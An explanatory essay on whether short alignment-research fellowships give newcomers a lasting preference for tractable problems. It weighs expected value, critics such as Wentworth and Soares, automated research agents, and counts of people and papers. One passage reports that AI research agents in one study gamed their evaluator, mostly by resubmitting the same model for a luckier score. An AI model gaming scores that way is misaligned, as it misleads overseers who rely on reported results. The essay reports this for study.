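# Whether training on tractable problems gives alignment researchers a lasting streetlight habit

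## The claim that early training teaches researchers to avoid hard problems

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Its main concern is future systems that may outperform people at most tasks. Many newcomers learn the work through a project of a few months under an experienced mentor. Some critics think that because a short project has to produce something presentable, it gives newcomers a lasting preference for problems that yield presentable results. In their view, this draws the field away from the harder problems on which safety may depend.

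Some alignment problems yield results much sooner than others. Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a language model is lying on instruction. She writes a few thousand prompts, half of which tell the model to lie, and records the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. She then trains a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is lying. Training takes minutes, and she can measure the probe's accuracy on held-out prompts the same day. The whole project, including the writing, takes a few weeks, and she has an accuracy figure to report whether or not the probe works.

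Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners judge its work by a camera feed. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The feed looks fine, but the system's internal computations may well represent the theft. Getting the system to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The probe recipe fails here because it needs labelled examples, and people can label only the cases in which they can tell what happened. On those cases, a probe that tracks what a person watching the feed would believe scores just as well as a probe that tracks the system's own information about the diamond. The two probes give different answers only in cases that nobody can label. A researcher can spend a year on this problem and finish with a list of ideas that do not work.

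### The streetlight story and the terms that go with it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opened *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024 with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He used "streetlighting" for what he thinks most of the field is doing. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced the joke back as far as the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue hunts for it in Copley Square.

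The joke is unfair to researchers in one respect. Unlike the drunk, who knows where his keys are, alignment researchers don't know where the solutions are, and they disagree about where to look. The terms of the comparison therefore need some care.

*Tractability* is how much progress one can expect from a given amount of work on a problem. *Legibility* is how easily outsiders such as funders, reviewers or employers can see that someone made progress. The probe project is both tractable and legible, but a year on ELK that rules out a whole family of approaches is progress that an employer may struggle to see. A *core problem* is one that someone believes researchers must solve before anyone can make very capable AI safe. There is no agreed list of core problems. Wentworth counts the sensor-tampering part of ELK as one, because tampering can hide a failure completely, which removes the feedback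 engineers normally use to find and fix faults.

*Streetlighting* is working on a problem because it yields results easily, when a harder problem would be worth more even after allowing for the chance of failure. Training probes, for example, is streetlighting only if the researcher has a better use of her time. A *streetlight habit* is a preference for quick, legible results that a person acquires in training and keeps afterwards, and that is stronger than the odds of success justify. Someone who streetlights for one summer because a grant requires it may not have the habit.

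### How newcomers learn the work

People usually enter alignment research through a series of programmes. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* begins with a three-day hackathon or a thirty-hour online sprint, followed by part-time, unpaid online fellowships whose main goal is a first strong research result, and then more selective fellowships. Most fellowships last about three months. The roadmap puts the chance of admission at about 20% for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, one of the less selective programmes, for people who applied to three to five projects, and at about 5% for the summer 2026 round of MATS.

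MATS is a non-profit research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with mentors from AI companies, research institutes and government bodies. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers. MATS announced that its summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It has moved to three cohorts a year. The current cohort runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. The next is scheduled to run for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and pays $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month in computing for technical projects.

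Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks progress and clears obstacles. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium in the last weeks. Mentors supply many of the projects. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch ideas at the start, fellows take about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and each fellow has an assigned project from the second week. Fellows in this stream often get further funding to finish, and the work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

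MATS fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts roughly 80% of these applicants, and it reported that about 75% of all fellows continue.

Other fellowships have a similar structure. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants in teams of three or four. The Pivotal Research Fellowship, also in London, takes about 25 people at a time (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September (OpenAI, 2026).

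| Programme | Length | How the project starts | What fellows produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | Mentor and fellow settle it together, often from the mentor's list | Research plan, symposium talk, often a paper later |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Participants assess a handful of projects for one week, then rank them | A submitted paper |
| Pivotal (Häberli and colleagues) | 9 weeks, plus up to 6 months | Each fellow works with an external mentor | Usually a paper or policy brief |
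| Anthropic | 4 months | Mentors pitch empirical questions | A public output such as a paper |
| OpenAI | Just under 5 months | Fellows work with mentors, within listed priority areas | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

### Why short programmes lean towards fast feedback

Training programs favor tractable problems mostly because the programs are short. A twelve-week program has sixty working days. If each experiment takes three days, a fellow can run about twenty in sequence, be wrong most of the time, and find out why. If a problem takes a quarter to yield an answer, she gets one attempt, and when it fails she can't tell whether the idea was bad, the execution was bad, or the problem was hard. That is a real drawback for someone learning to do research, however valuable the problem is.

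Limited supervision also favours tractable problems. At an hour a week, a fellow may have ten or twelve hours with the mentor in total, and must rely on experiments to find mistakes the rest of the time. The extension begins about two weeks after the main programme ends, and whoever judges the application has a couple of months of work to go on. A fellow who better understands why ELK is hard may deserve the money as much as one with a working probe, but has a harder case to make.

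Mentors are open about favouring tractable work. Neel Nanda, who had worked with about 60 MATS scholars on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) by the summer 2026 listing, identifies the obstacles to a good outcome when very capable AI arrives, then picks those that can be "tractably studied on today's models". Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, tells applicants that executing fast is highly important and that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed from scratch. LASR Labs contrasts itself with programmes of "open-ended exploration" and offers participants a published result as evidence that they can do research. In the same announcement, it says the choice of question is often the highest-leverage decision in a project. The programme sets aside the first of its thirteen weeks for that choice, though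 participants choose among projects that someone else has already judged a team can finish.

There are exceptions. The summer 2026 MATS cohort included a stream in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when people could justifiably trust them. Applicants needed skill in both fields, and fellows had until about the second week to choose a topic. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, took fellows for theoretical work on explaining how neural networks behave.

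MATS itself seems to consider its three-month program too short for some problems. In August 2026 it opened a Residency of 6 to 24 months, writing in the announcement that foundational challenges often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort". But the Residency takes at most 30 people a year and only accepts experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so newcomers are limited to the three-month program.

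### From the complaint to a claim one can test

Wentworth's post is the best-known version of the complaint, but it is mostly not about training. He assumes that the large majority of the field is streetlighting and asks why. His "first and largest" answer is a *selection effect*, which changes who stays in the field without changing anyone's preferences. People on easy problems get results and funding and stay, while people on hard ones stall and leave. He adds that newcomers tend to flinch from hard problems when they see no way to begin. He names recruitment as the main thing that went wrong. He argues that university clubs bring in undergraduates who lack the technical background to get a foothold on core problems, which he thinks takes roughly the level of a physics postdoc.

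Wentworth discusses training chiefly as a remedy that he tried and gave up on. He found no substitute for years of technical study. This is in slight tension with the idea that a fellowship gives people a lasting bad habit, since a few months that are too short to build an ability might also be too short to form a lasting taste. Both could be true, since tastes may form faster than skills. But a reader could accept everything in Wentworth's post without accepting that training causes researchers to avoid hard problems. If he is right about selection, a field could fill up with people working on easy problems even if no programme had changed anyone's mind.

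The strict claim about training is therefore narrower, and it holds only if each of four links does:

1. Mentors and organisers choose training projects for their quick results.
2. Work on such projects changes what trainees prefer.
3. The change lasts once the programme and its pressures end.
4. It affects enough people to shift the field away from more important work.

Someone who gives each of the claim's four links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance.

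The programmes' own descriptions largely support the claim about project choice, with the theory streams as the main exception. They don't show how much is lost by requiring quick projects. A mentor who starts with important problems and keeps only those that can be finished quickly may lose little, or may lose the problems that matter most.

A change in preference is much harder to establish. MATS fellows apply to particular streams because the research interests them, so a fellow who leaves with a taste for fast experiments may have arrived with it. Her beliefs may also have changed while her tastes did not. If she has watched probe projects succeed and ELK projects stall, she has good reason to revise her estimate of their odds, and acting on a better estimate is not the kind of habit at issue here. Testimony from former fellows is mixed. Robert Krzyzanowski credits MATS with "legible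 and significant research outputs" that gave him the confidence to keep moving into the field full-time. Thomas Larsen recalls that before MATS he was studying a branch of mathematics because he liked it, and that afterwards he felt able to focus on the most important parts of the problem. His mentors were Wentworth and Nate Soares, another critic of research that avoids the hard parts, so the direction of any effect may depend heavily on the mentor. MATS chose both statements for its home page, and they are weak evidence for anything beyond that possibility.

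It is hard to tell whether a change lasts because the pressures seldom end with the programme. Three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to an extension, and over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows took full-time jobs at Anthropic. If a former fellow still picks quick projects two years later, two other explanations would look the same as a habit from outside. One is an *incentive effect*: her choice follows from current funding, publication or hiring terms and would change with them. The other is *skill lock-in*: she stays with a kind of problem because her skills fit it and retraining would take a lot of time and effort.

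The last link concerns *field composition*, the way people and papers spread over research areas at a given time. Training programmes produce enough researchers to affect it. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, which is more than 300 people if the right base is the 446 fellows it counted when it opened applications for summer 2026. Adding the alumni of other programmes would count some people twice, since Pivotal's alumni, for example, include people who went on to Anthropic's fellowship. Head counts also leave out what these people would have done otherwise. A software engineer who now trains probes, but would never otherwise have entered the field, has not reduced the number of people working on ELK. The field moves away from harder work only if training diverts people who would have attempted it, or if the growing number of quick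 projects takes mentors and money that harder work would have had.

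## Deciding when a tractable problem is the wrong choice

Training can pull researchers away from more important work only if some of the quick projects they later choose are the wrong ones, and many are not. To identify the wrong ones, a researcher can estimate the value of solving each problem she might take up and the chance that her own work will solve it, then multiply the two.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Solving a hard problem would be worth 100, and a researcher has a 5% chance of solving it in a year, which gives a score of 5. Solving an easy problem would be worth 5, and she has a 60% chance of solving it in a year, which gives a score of 3. She should take the hard problem, although she has a 95% chance of failing. If her chance of solving the hard problem were 2%, it would score 2 and the easy problem would be the right choice. The two problems score the same when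 her chance on the hard one is 3%.

Much of the disagreement about streetlighting is over whether a year of work on the harder problem has closer to a 5% or a 2% chance of success. Nobody can measure that chance, because nobody can repeat the same year of research a hundred times. So two people can agree about how much each problem matters and still disagree about whether a researcher who chooses the tractable one is streetlighting.

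The two scores are comparable only if they cover the same amount of work. If the easy problem takes three months and there are three more like it, a year of easy problems scores 12 and comfortably beats the hard one. That advantage lasts only until the good easy problems run out.

Work on the hard problem may also be useful without solving it. Suppose a year of work has a 30% chance of ruling out a line of attack, and that this would be worth 5 to the people who would otherwise have tried it. That adds 1.5 to the hard problem's expected value, raising it from 2 to 3.5 and putting it ahead again. A researcher who counts only results that an employer can see will miss this value.

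Finally, she should count only the chance that her work makes the difference. If someone else has an even chance of solving the easy problem that year anyway, her contribution to it is worth 1.5 instead of 3.

Published comparisons use much coarser scales. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author rated a list of open safety problems, giving each up to three dots for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on a problem) and tractability. Work on stopping AI systems from gaining more power than they need got three, three and two. Using AI for research in moral philosophy got three, three and one. Four alignment problems on the list got full marks for importance and neglectedness, so only tractability separates them. The list covers only problems that suit experiments on machine-learning systems, so it leaves out any problem that nobody yet knows how to study by experiment.

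### What a habit adds to the judgment

A researcher with a streetlight habit overrates quick results without noticing. Suppose she scores the easy problem at 6 when it deserves 3. If the hard problem has a 5% chance of success, she will now wrongly choose the easy one.

| Chance of solving the hard problem | Hard problem's score | Easy problem's score | Better choice | Her choice if a habit doubles the easy score |
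|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | Easy | Easy |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | Hard | Easy |
| 7% | 7 | 3 | Hard | Hard |

The habit changes her choice only when the hard problem scores between 3 and 6, meaning its chance of success is between 3% and 6%. Below that range the easy problem is better anyway, and above it she picks the hard problem despite the bonus. So a researcher can have the habit for years without it leading her to a worse choice, and a long run of quick projects is weak evidence that she has it.

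The same reasoning shows that the damage is limited. If the habit inflates the easy problem's score by a factor of *b*, she wrongly chooses it only when the hard problem is worth less than *b* times as much. Any single choice therefore loses less than 1 − 1/*b* of the value she could have had. If the habit doubles the score, that is less than half. In the example she gets 3 where she could have had 5, a loss of 40%. To do a great deal of damage, the habit would have to inflate quick results several times over or affect very many people.

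A researcher may also pick the easy problem because she wrongly believes that her chance of solving the hard one is 2%. She needs no bonus to make that choice. Better evidence about the odds should change her mind, but it won't sway someone with the habit, who may already accept that the scores are 5 and 3.

### The case for choosing tractable problems

One researcher who replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible use of tractability, and that the field goes wrong only when people stop asking about relevance as well. The critic cites Redwood Research, a non-profit lab, as an example of weighing both. Redwood moved away from interpretability because explaining enough of a model's thinking to solve alignment seemed too hard and other plans had come to seem workable.

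The critic also argues that many so-called core problems are not yet problems anyone can work on. For example, "We don't know what is going on inside these models" is an observation, whereas "Edit a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data" is a task, and a researcher can tell when she has failed at it. The critic says people make progress on hard problems only by turning them into tasks like this, and that simplifying a problem or solving an easier version first is standard practice in mathematics and engineering. Wentworth, however, lists these moves among the ways researchers avoid hard problems.

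I would rather ask whether the simplified version keeps the difficulty. Training a probe only on cases that people can label removes the difficulty of ELK. But a researcher could build a small system in which she knows whether the diamond is still in the vault, hide those answers from her method, and see whether a probe trained on the easy cases is still accurate on the others. That project might also take three months. The critic concedes that someone has to solve the hard version eventually, unless alignment turns out to be easy.

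The critic's second objection is that theorists disagree about which problems are core. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If every list of core problems is different, most of the lists are wrong, and a researcher who commits to one may spend years on something irrelevant. In the example, if there is only a 40% chance that the hard problem is core, its score drops from 5 to 2 and the easy problem scores higher. But the easy problem's value also depends on assumptions, so a fair comparison has to discount both scores.

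This is why the critic worries about *perseveration*, staying too long with a problem or approach that isn't working, and guesses that it has harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting has. The critic's main example is decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which the critic thinks once took about 30% of alignment researchers' time. That figure is a recollection that the critic asked readers to correct if it was wrong, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The critic also suspects that MIRI worked on decision theory partly because it was the problem MIRI could best hire for, among those it thought needed solving. If so, the main example of perseveration began as a kind of streetlighting. This account of MIRI's motives is also one person's understanding of what its leaders were thinking around 2012.

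In the invented example, a researcher who stays on the hard problem when her chance of success has fallen to 1% loses as much as the researcher with the habit. She gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.

Perseveration is also hard to recognise. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that her approach has a 10% chance of success each year and that it can never work. Her chance of success in the first year is 5%. Each failed year makes it more likely that the approach can never work, but only slowly. After eight years of failure, her chance for the next year is still just above 3%, where the two problems tie, and it drops to 2.8% only after the ninth. Colleagues would have called her stubborn long before that. In practice she would see other signs of failure and could give up sooner, but there are fewer of these signs when feedback is slow.

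### The case that most research misses the hard part

Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposite case in 2022 by going through other researchers' plans and asking whether each dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn. This is when an AI system's abilities begin to extend far beyond what it was trained on, but whatever kept its behaviour in line does not extend with them. He thinks most plans assume this won't happen.

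His treatment of ELK is the most useful example here, because ELK has so far been the model of a hard problem. Suppose researchers train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main one knows. Soares sees two ways this could fail at the turn. The main system may gain its new abilities by some route other than training, much as people gained most of their technical knowledge through culture rather than genes. Correcting it through training would then no longer work well. Its concepts may also change so much that the second system can't read them. If the second system keeps up, it must have become very capable itself, and researchers then have to keep it honest too.

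So Wentworth counts part of ELK as a core problem, while Soares thinks the proposal for solving it avoids the core problem. They are allies, and Soares says Wentworth's own research, on whether different minds settle on the same concepts, attacks the real difficulty, though he doubts it will work. This split between allies supports the critic's point about disagreement, but Soares could still be right about the sharp left turn.

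Soares sums up his fear as "death by problem not assailed". He thinks the problem is of ordinary difficulty and that hardly anyone is working on it. He says most newcomers end up studying some feature of present systems that has little to do with the difficulties he expects later. He endorses interpretability as an exception, but thinks its researchers are aiming for much lower, more achievable targets than the ones that would help.

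His claim is mostly about the value of solving each problem, so it isn't refuted by the small chance of solving the hard one. If the sharp left turn is real, solving the easy problem may be worth nothing. Keeping the invented numbers, suppose the easy problem is worth 5 only if there is no such turn, and the hard one is worth 100 only if there is. With a 5% chance of solving the hard problem, a researcher should choose it if she thinks the turn is more than 37.5% likely. With a 1% chance, she needs to think it is more than 75% likely. Soares would choose the hard problem in both cases, while many of the people whose plans he discusses would choose the easy one.

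Soares doesn't expect present systems to settle the matter, and says his model does not predict much more advance evidence than researchers already have. He may be right, but that leaves people who start with different estimates no obvious way to converge, and a newcomer has to decide largely on whose arguments she trusts. Soares also wrote the other side of most of the dialogues in his post. He says he checked few of them with the people concerned and probably misunderstood some of their plans, so the post is best read as a list of challenges to those plans.

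His argument is also more about the field than about any one researcher. He says he would begin to think the odds might be good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent attempts, even if he doubted each one. A field can have too few such attempts while many of the people doing easier work have chosen well for themselves, given their skills and chances.

### How AI that does research shifts the balance

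AI systems can now do some alignment research, and they are much better at some kinds than others. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explained in 2025 why one might expect this. Some work has a numerical measure of success, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Ordinary empirical science also requires judging whether an experiment was good and what it means, but further experiments and sometimes proofs help settle disputes. In conceptual research, such as working out what would count as a trustworthy agent, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing. Developers can train an AI system against a good check, or at least see whether it is improving, but where the only check is argument, they may not be able to tell good work from work that merely sounds good.

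Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the most measurable kind of work. They took ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. The agents each read what others had tried, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score from a separate evaluator. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero.

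For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which is a reason for caution in any project judged by a single metric.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. They had ideas for seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans had one attempt and no chance to learn from the result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents cost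 about $4 an hour, and the people $150.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, a monitor caught 39 involving cheating, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as a success. They also warn that the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, such as ELK. Chen did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a training project has shown that AI agents can do much of the work in many training projects.

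In one test on open-ended questions, by contrast, agents did poorly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but people who had written the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

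The way the agents failed bears directly on problem selection. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and settled for something weaker. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed course much after that. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They left the hard question too early and then stayed too long with the weaker one. People accuse alignment researchers of both errors, and the agents made something like each of them.

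Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one system. They had not yet tested newer models, and the result may not hold for long. Still, both questions called for experiments and not just argument, and they belong to the ordinary empirical science that Carlsmith expected to be fairly easy to check. This suggests that agents have trouble with research judgment well before they reach conceptual work.

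Automated research mainly changes how much a researcher choosing a problem now would add. Suppose automated researchers would solve the easy problem without her five times out of six. Her contribution then falls from 3 to 0.5, and the hard problem becomes the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.5%. The threshold was 3% before. Even if her streetlight habit made her double the easy problem's score, she would switch at a 2% chance, provided she had noticed that the odds had changed.

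Tractable work can still be a good choice. Automated researchers need someone to choose or build their benchmarks, and a new or rare failure may not have one. Turning a vague worry into something an agent can measure often takes a few months, and may now be worth more than fixing a failure that already has a benchmark. Agents can also do much of the engineering on a hard problem, which raises the chance of solving it.

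Carlsmith gives a further reason to value empirical work. He thinks safe superintelligence will probably require conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Automated empirical researchers could then run many experiments on ways of checking AI work, including conceptual work. If he is right, some easy problems are worth more than they look because solving them helps with the hard ones later. But if Soares is right, improvements made on today's systems may fail when people start to depend on them, and the easy problems keep their low score.

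## Measuring which problems the field works on

Critics of tractable research make claims about how many researchers work on which problems. Wentworth assumes that the large majority of alignment researchers are streetlighting, and Soares thinks hardly anyone is working on the difficulty he fears most. Counting who works on what can show whether the field is lopsided, and so whether there is anything for a streetlight habit to explain. It can't show that these researchers chose badly, since that depends on how valuable the alternatives were and how likely they were to succeed.

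### Counting people

In September 2025 a researcher published a table of 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work, giving each one a founding year, a research category and an estimated staff in FTEs. One FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person's full working time for a year. The accompanying post reports about 620 active FTEs and growth of about 21% a year, which would mean roughly 750 by now. (The rows for organisations still open add up to 624, which barely changes the shares below.)

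Agent foundations has 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the total, in three groups. MIRI had another 10 until 2024, when it more than halved the category by moving from technical research to advocacy. Interpretability has 122 FTEs (20%). Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, have 100 (16%). The largest category is "miscellaneous", with 210 FTEs, a third of the field.

Each organisation gets only one category, which matters most for the large ones. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Anthropic also does other research, such as Chen and colleagues' work on automated researchers. All 30 of Google DeepMind's count as miscellaneous, although Nanda and Conmy, who supervise interpretability research at MATS, worked there in 2025. Moving all of Anthropic's staff to other categories would lower interpretability's share of the field to 13%. Moving all of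 Google DeepMind's staff into interpretability instead would raise it to 24%.

The table also leaves people out. Its compiler found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has 10 FTEs in the table, replied that the true figure was about 18. The researcher added that many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The compiler agreed that the table counts only people at safety organisations. The table also overcounts by listing Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. MATS has 20, presumably its staff, so the table leaves out most of the fellows whose preferences are in dispute.

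The biggest uncertainty is whom to count as an alignment researcher. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of the field, estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Most of them are in the post-training teams of AI companies, and few can be in the table, which gives OpenAI 15 FTEs and Meta 5. Adding 500 FTEs would cut agent foundations to 0.7% of the field and interpretability to 11%. The table also omits some theorists who work alone, but there would have to be a lot of them to offset this.

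### Counting papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers rather than people to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. It almost never does, and none of the safety abstracts names a Black community. The same data also show which subjects safety researchers study. They cover the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks from 2020 to 2025. A language model picked out the papers that seemed to be about safety. A closely related model then reread those with longer instructions, dropped the ones in which safety was a side issue, and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 papers one of 19 subjects.

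Interpretability accounts for 761 of the papers (34.9%). Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to expose its faults, accounts for 422 (19.3%), and alignment training for 398 (18.2%). Agent foundations accounts for 37 (1.7%).

The subject labels seem fairly reliable. A second language model from a different family assigned the same broad subject group to 85% of the papers in a sample, far more than chance would produce. Deciding which papers are about safety is harder and depends heavily on the definition. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, whose dataset includes many of the same papers, used a broader definition and classified 1,882 of the papers they shared with Silva as safety research. Silva's first pass put only 27% of those under safety and 63% under reliability or general machine learning. Silva is more generous with interpretability, counting any paper that gives general insight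 into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model.

Paper counts also overstate the share of researchers doing work that yields papers quickly. Suppose half of a field's researchers work on easy problems and publish three papers a year each, while the other half work on hard problems and publish one every two years. Hard problems then account for 14% of the papers. In general, if a fraction *h* of researchers work on hard problems and the others publish *r* times as many papers each, the share of papers on hard problems is *h* / (*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)). In 2025, agent foundations had 1.3% of the headcount and 0.6% of the conference papers, which gives a rough guess of about 2 for *r*. That guess is weak because the two counts cover largely different people.

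The conferences also miss some tractable work. Silva found two papers in six years on AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control for one year. The conference data leave out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, and some control papers may be classified under other subjects. Either way, a subject missing from the main conferences isn't necessarily hard.

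Silva also recorded what kind of evidence each paper relies on. Automated metrics, which are scores a program computes without human judgment, appear in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the AI ethics papers. The high share in safety may reflect a strong preference for fast feedback, but hard problems can have automated metrics too. In the toy version of the diamond vault, for example, the metric is the probe's accuracy on the hidden answers. There is also no figure for machine learning in general, and these conferences may expect benchmark scores from everyone.

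### Counting research agendas

The latest edition of Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. For each agenda, the reviewers guessed which alignment problems it would help with if it succeeded, using a list that David Dalrymple (davidad) published in 2023. They linked 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six to the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction.

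These tags are closer than subject labels to what the streetlight dispute is about, but they cover only the value half of the value-times-chance test, since they record what success would be good for and not how likely it is. The tags are also applied loosely. Activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations to steer its behaviour, has the tag about human values, though part of its stated purpose is to "slightly encourage the model to be nice". Counting agendas is also a poor way to measure effort, because one agenda may have several hundred people working on it while another has four outputs and a handful of authors.

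Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They tried to include early and illegible work, but say that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", things someone could already write a paper about. A year spent ruling out approaches to ELK would probably not appear. So a review like this would make even a balanced field look skewed towards legible problems.

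The table below compares the three counts. The Arb Research shares come from adding up the outputs listed under each agenda, about 770 in all, excluding the sections on individual companies. An output can appear under more than one agenda.

| Kind of work | Headcount, 2025 | Silva, papers, 2020–2025 | Arb Research, outputs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Interpretability | 20% | 35% | 26% |
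| Evaluations | 16% | 6% | 16% |
| Red-teaming | No separate category | 19% | 7% |

The agreement on agent foundations is weaker than it looks. The 1.7% is an average over six years, and the figure for 2025 alone is 0.6%. Agent foundations is also a narrow category. Arb Research places it in a larger theory section with 65 outputs, or 8%, which also covers Wentworth's own agenda on whether different minds settle on the same concepts, the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks, and several kinds of research on AI systems that accept correction. Using agent foundations to measure work on hard problems gives a figure about one-sixth of the one for theory.

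ELK is listed under interpretability, as "extracting latent knowledge", rather than under theory, and has nine outputs. The same section lists eleven outputs for lie and deception detectors, the kind of project a newcomer can finish in a few weeks with a probe.

### Which side interpretability belongs on

No single label is accurate for a category that contains both a standard quick project and a standard hard problem, but estimates of how much of the field is streetlighting depend mostly on how such categories are labeled.

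Wentworth doesn't include interpretability in the work he criticises. When another researcher suggested in the comments on his post that interpretability might turn out to be what works, Wentworth mostly agreed. He said its culture is much closer to what he would expect of a field that doesn't streetlight, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be. Soares, as noted earlier, makes a similar exception.

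If agent foundations is the only work on core problems, 1.3% of the headcount works on them. If interpretability also counts, the figure is 21%. But Wentworth also said that 90% of interpretability research is poor, usually because of streetlighting. Counting agent foundations and only the remaining tenth of interpretability gives 20 people, or 3%. The same short exchange can therefore support either 3% or 21%, depending on which sentence one uses.

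| What counts as work on core problems | Share of headcount | Share of Silva's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | 1% | 2% |
| Plus a tenth of interpretability | 3% | 5% |
| Plus all of interpretability | 21% | 37% |
| Plus scalable oversight and model organisms | No separate category | 42% |

The last row follows the researcher Wentworth was answering, who named four other areas as plausibly good and said the list wasn't complete. The row adds only the two that Silva counts separately. One is scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The other is model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Wentworth thinks current work in both is useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. But an earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, describes scalable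 alignment as the core problem that barely anyone is trying to solve.

Others classify the problems differently. A commenter under Wentworth's post thinks too many junior researchers already go into interpretability, which would make it one of the clearest cases of the pattern Wentworth describes. Silva thinks the field's biggest omission is harm to people, especially Black people. Only 11% of safety papers mention such harm in any form, and none of the alignment researchers' lists of core problems would lead anyone to count those papers.

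A better count would classify projects one at a time. Someone could draw 200 recent safety projects at random from forum posts, preprints and conferences, and give them to two raters who disagree, perhaps a theorist who shares Wentworth's views and the head of an empirical team. Without knowing who did the work or where they trained, the raters would say which core problem each project bears on, if any, and whether its simplified version keeps the difficulty. If 10% of the projects passed, sampling error would put the true share between about 6% and 14%. That range is too wide to separate the first two rows of the table above, but it is narrower than the 18-point difference in headcount between counting all of interpretability and counting only a tenth of it.

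Comparing the two raters' totals would be more useful than looking at either one alone. Totals of 8% and 12% would give the field a rough answer. If the totals were 5% and 40%, more counting wouldn't help, and the raters would do better to discuss the projects they had marked differently.

### What a count can show

The field may need only a small share of its work to be on core problems. The researcher whom Wentworth was answering argued this by comparison with AI research. He thinks at least 90% of the papers at a big machine-learning conference are useless for building general AI, but that a few people doing good work have still been enough to bring it closer at an alarming rate.

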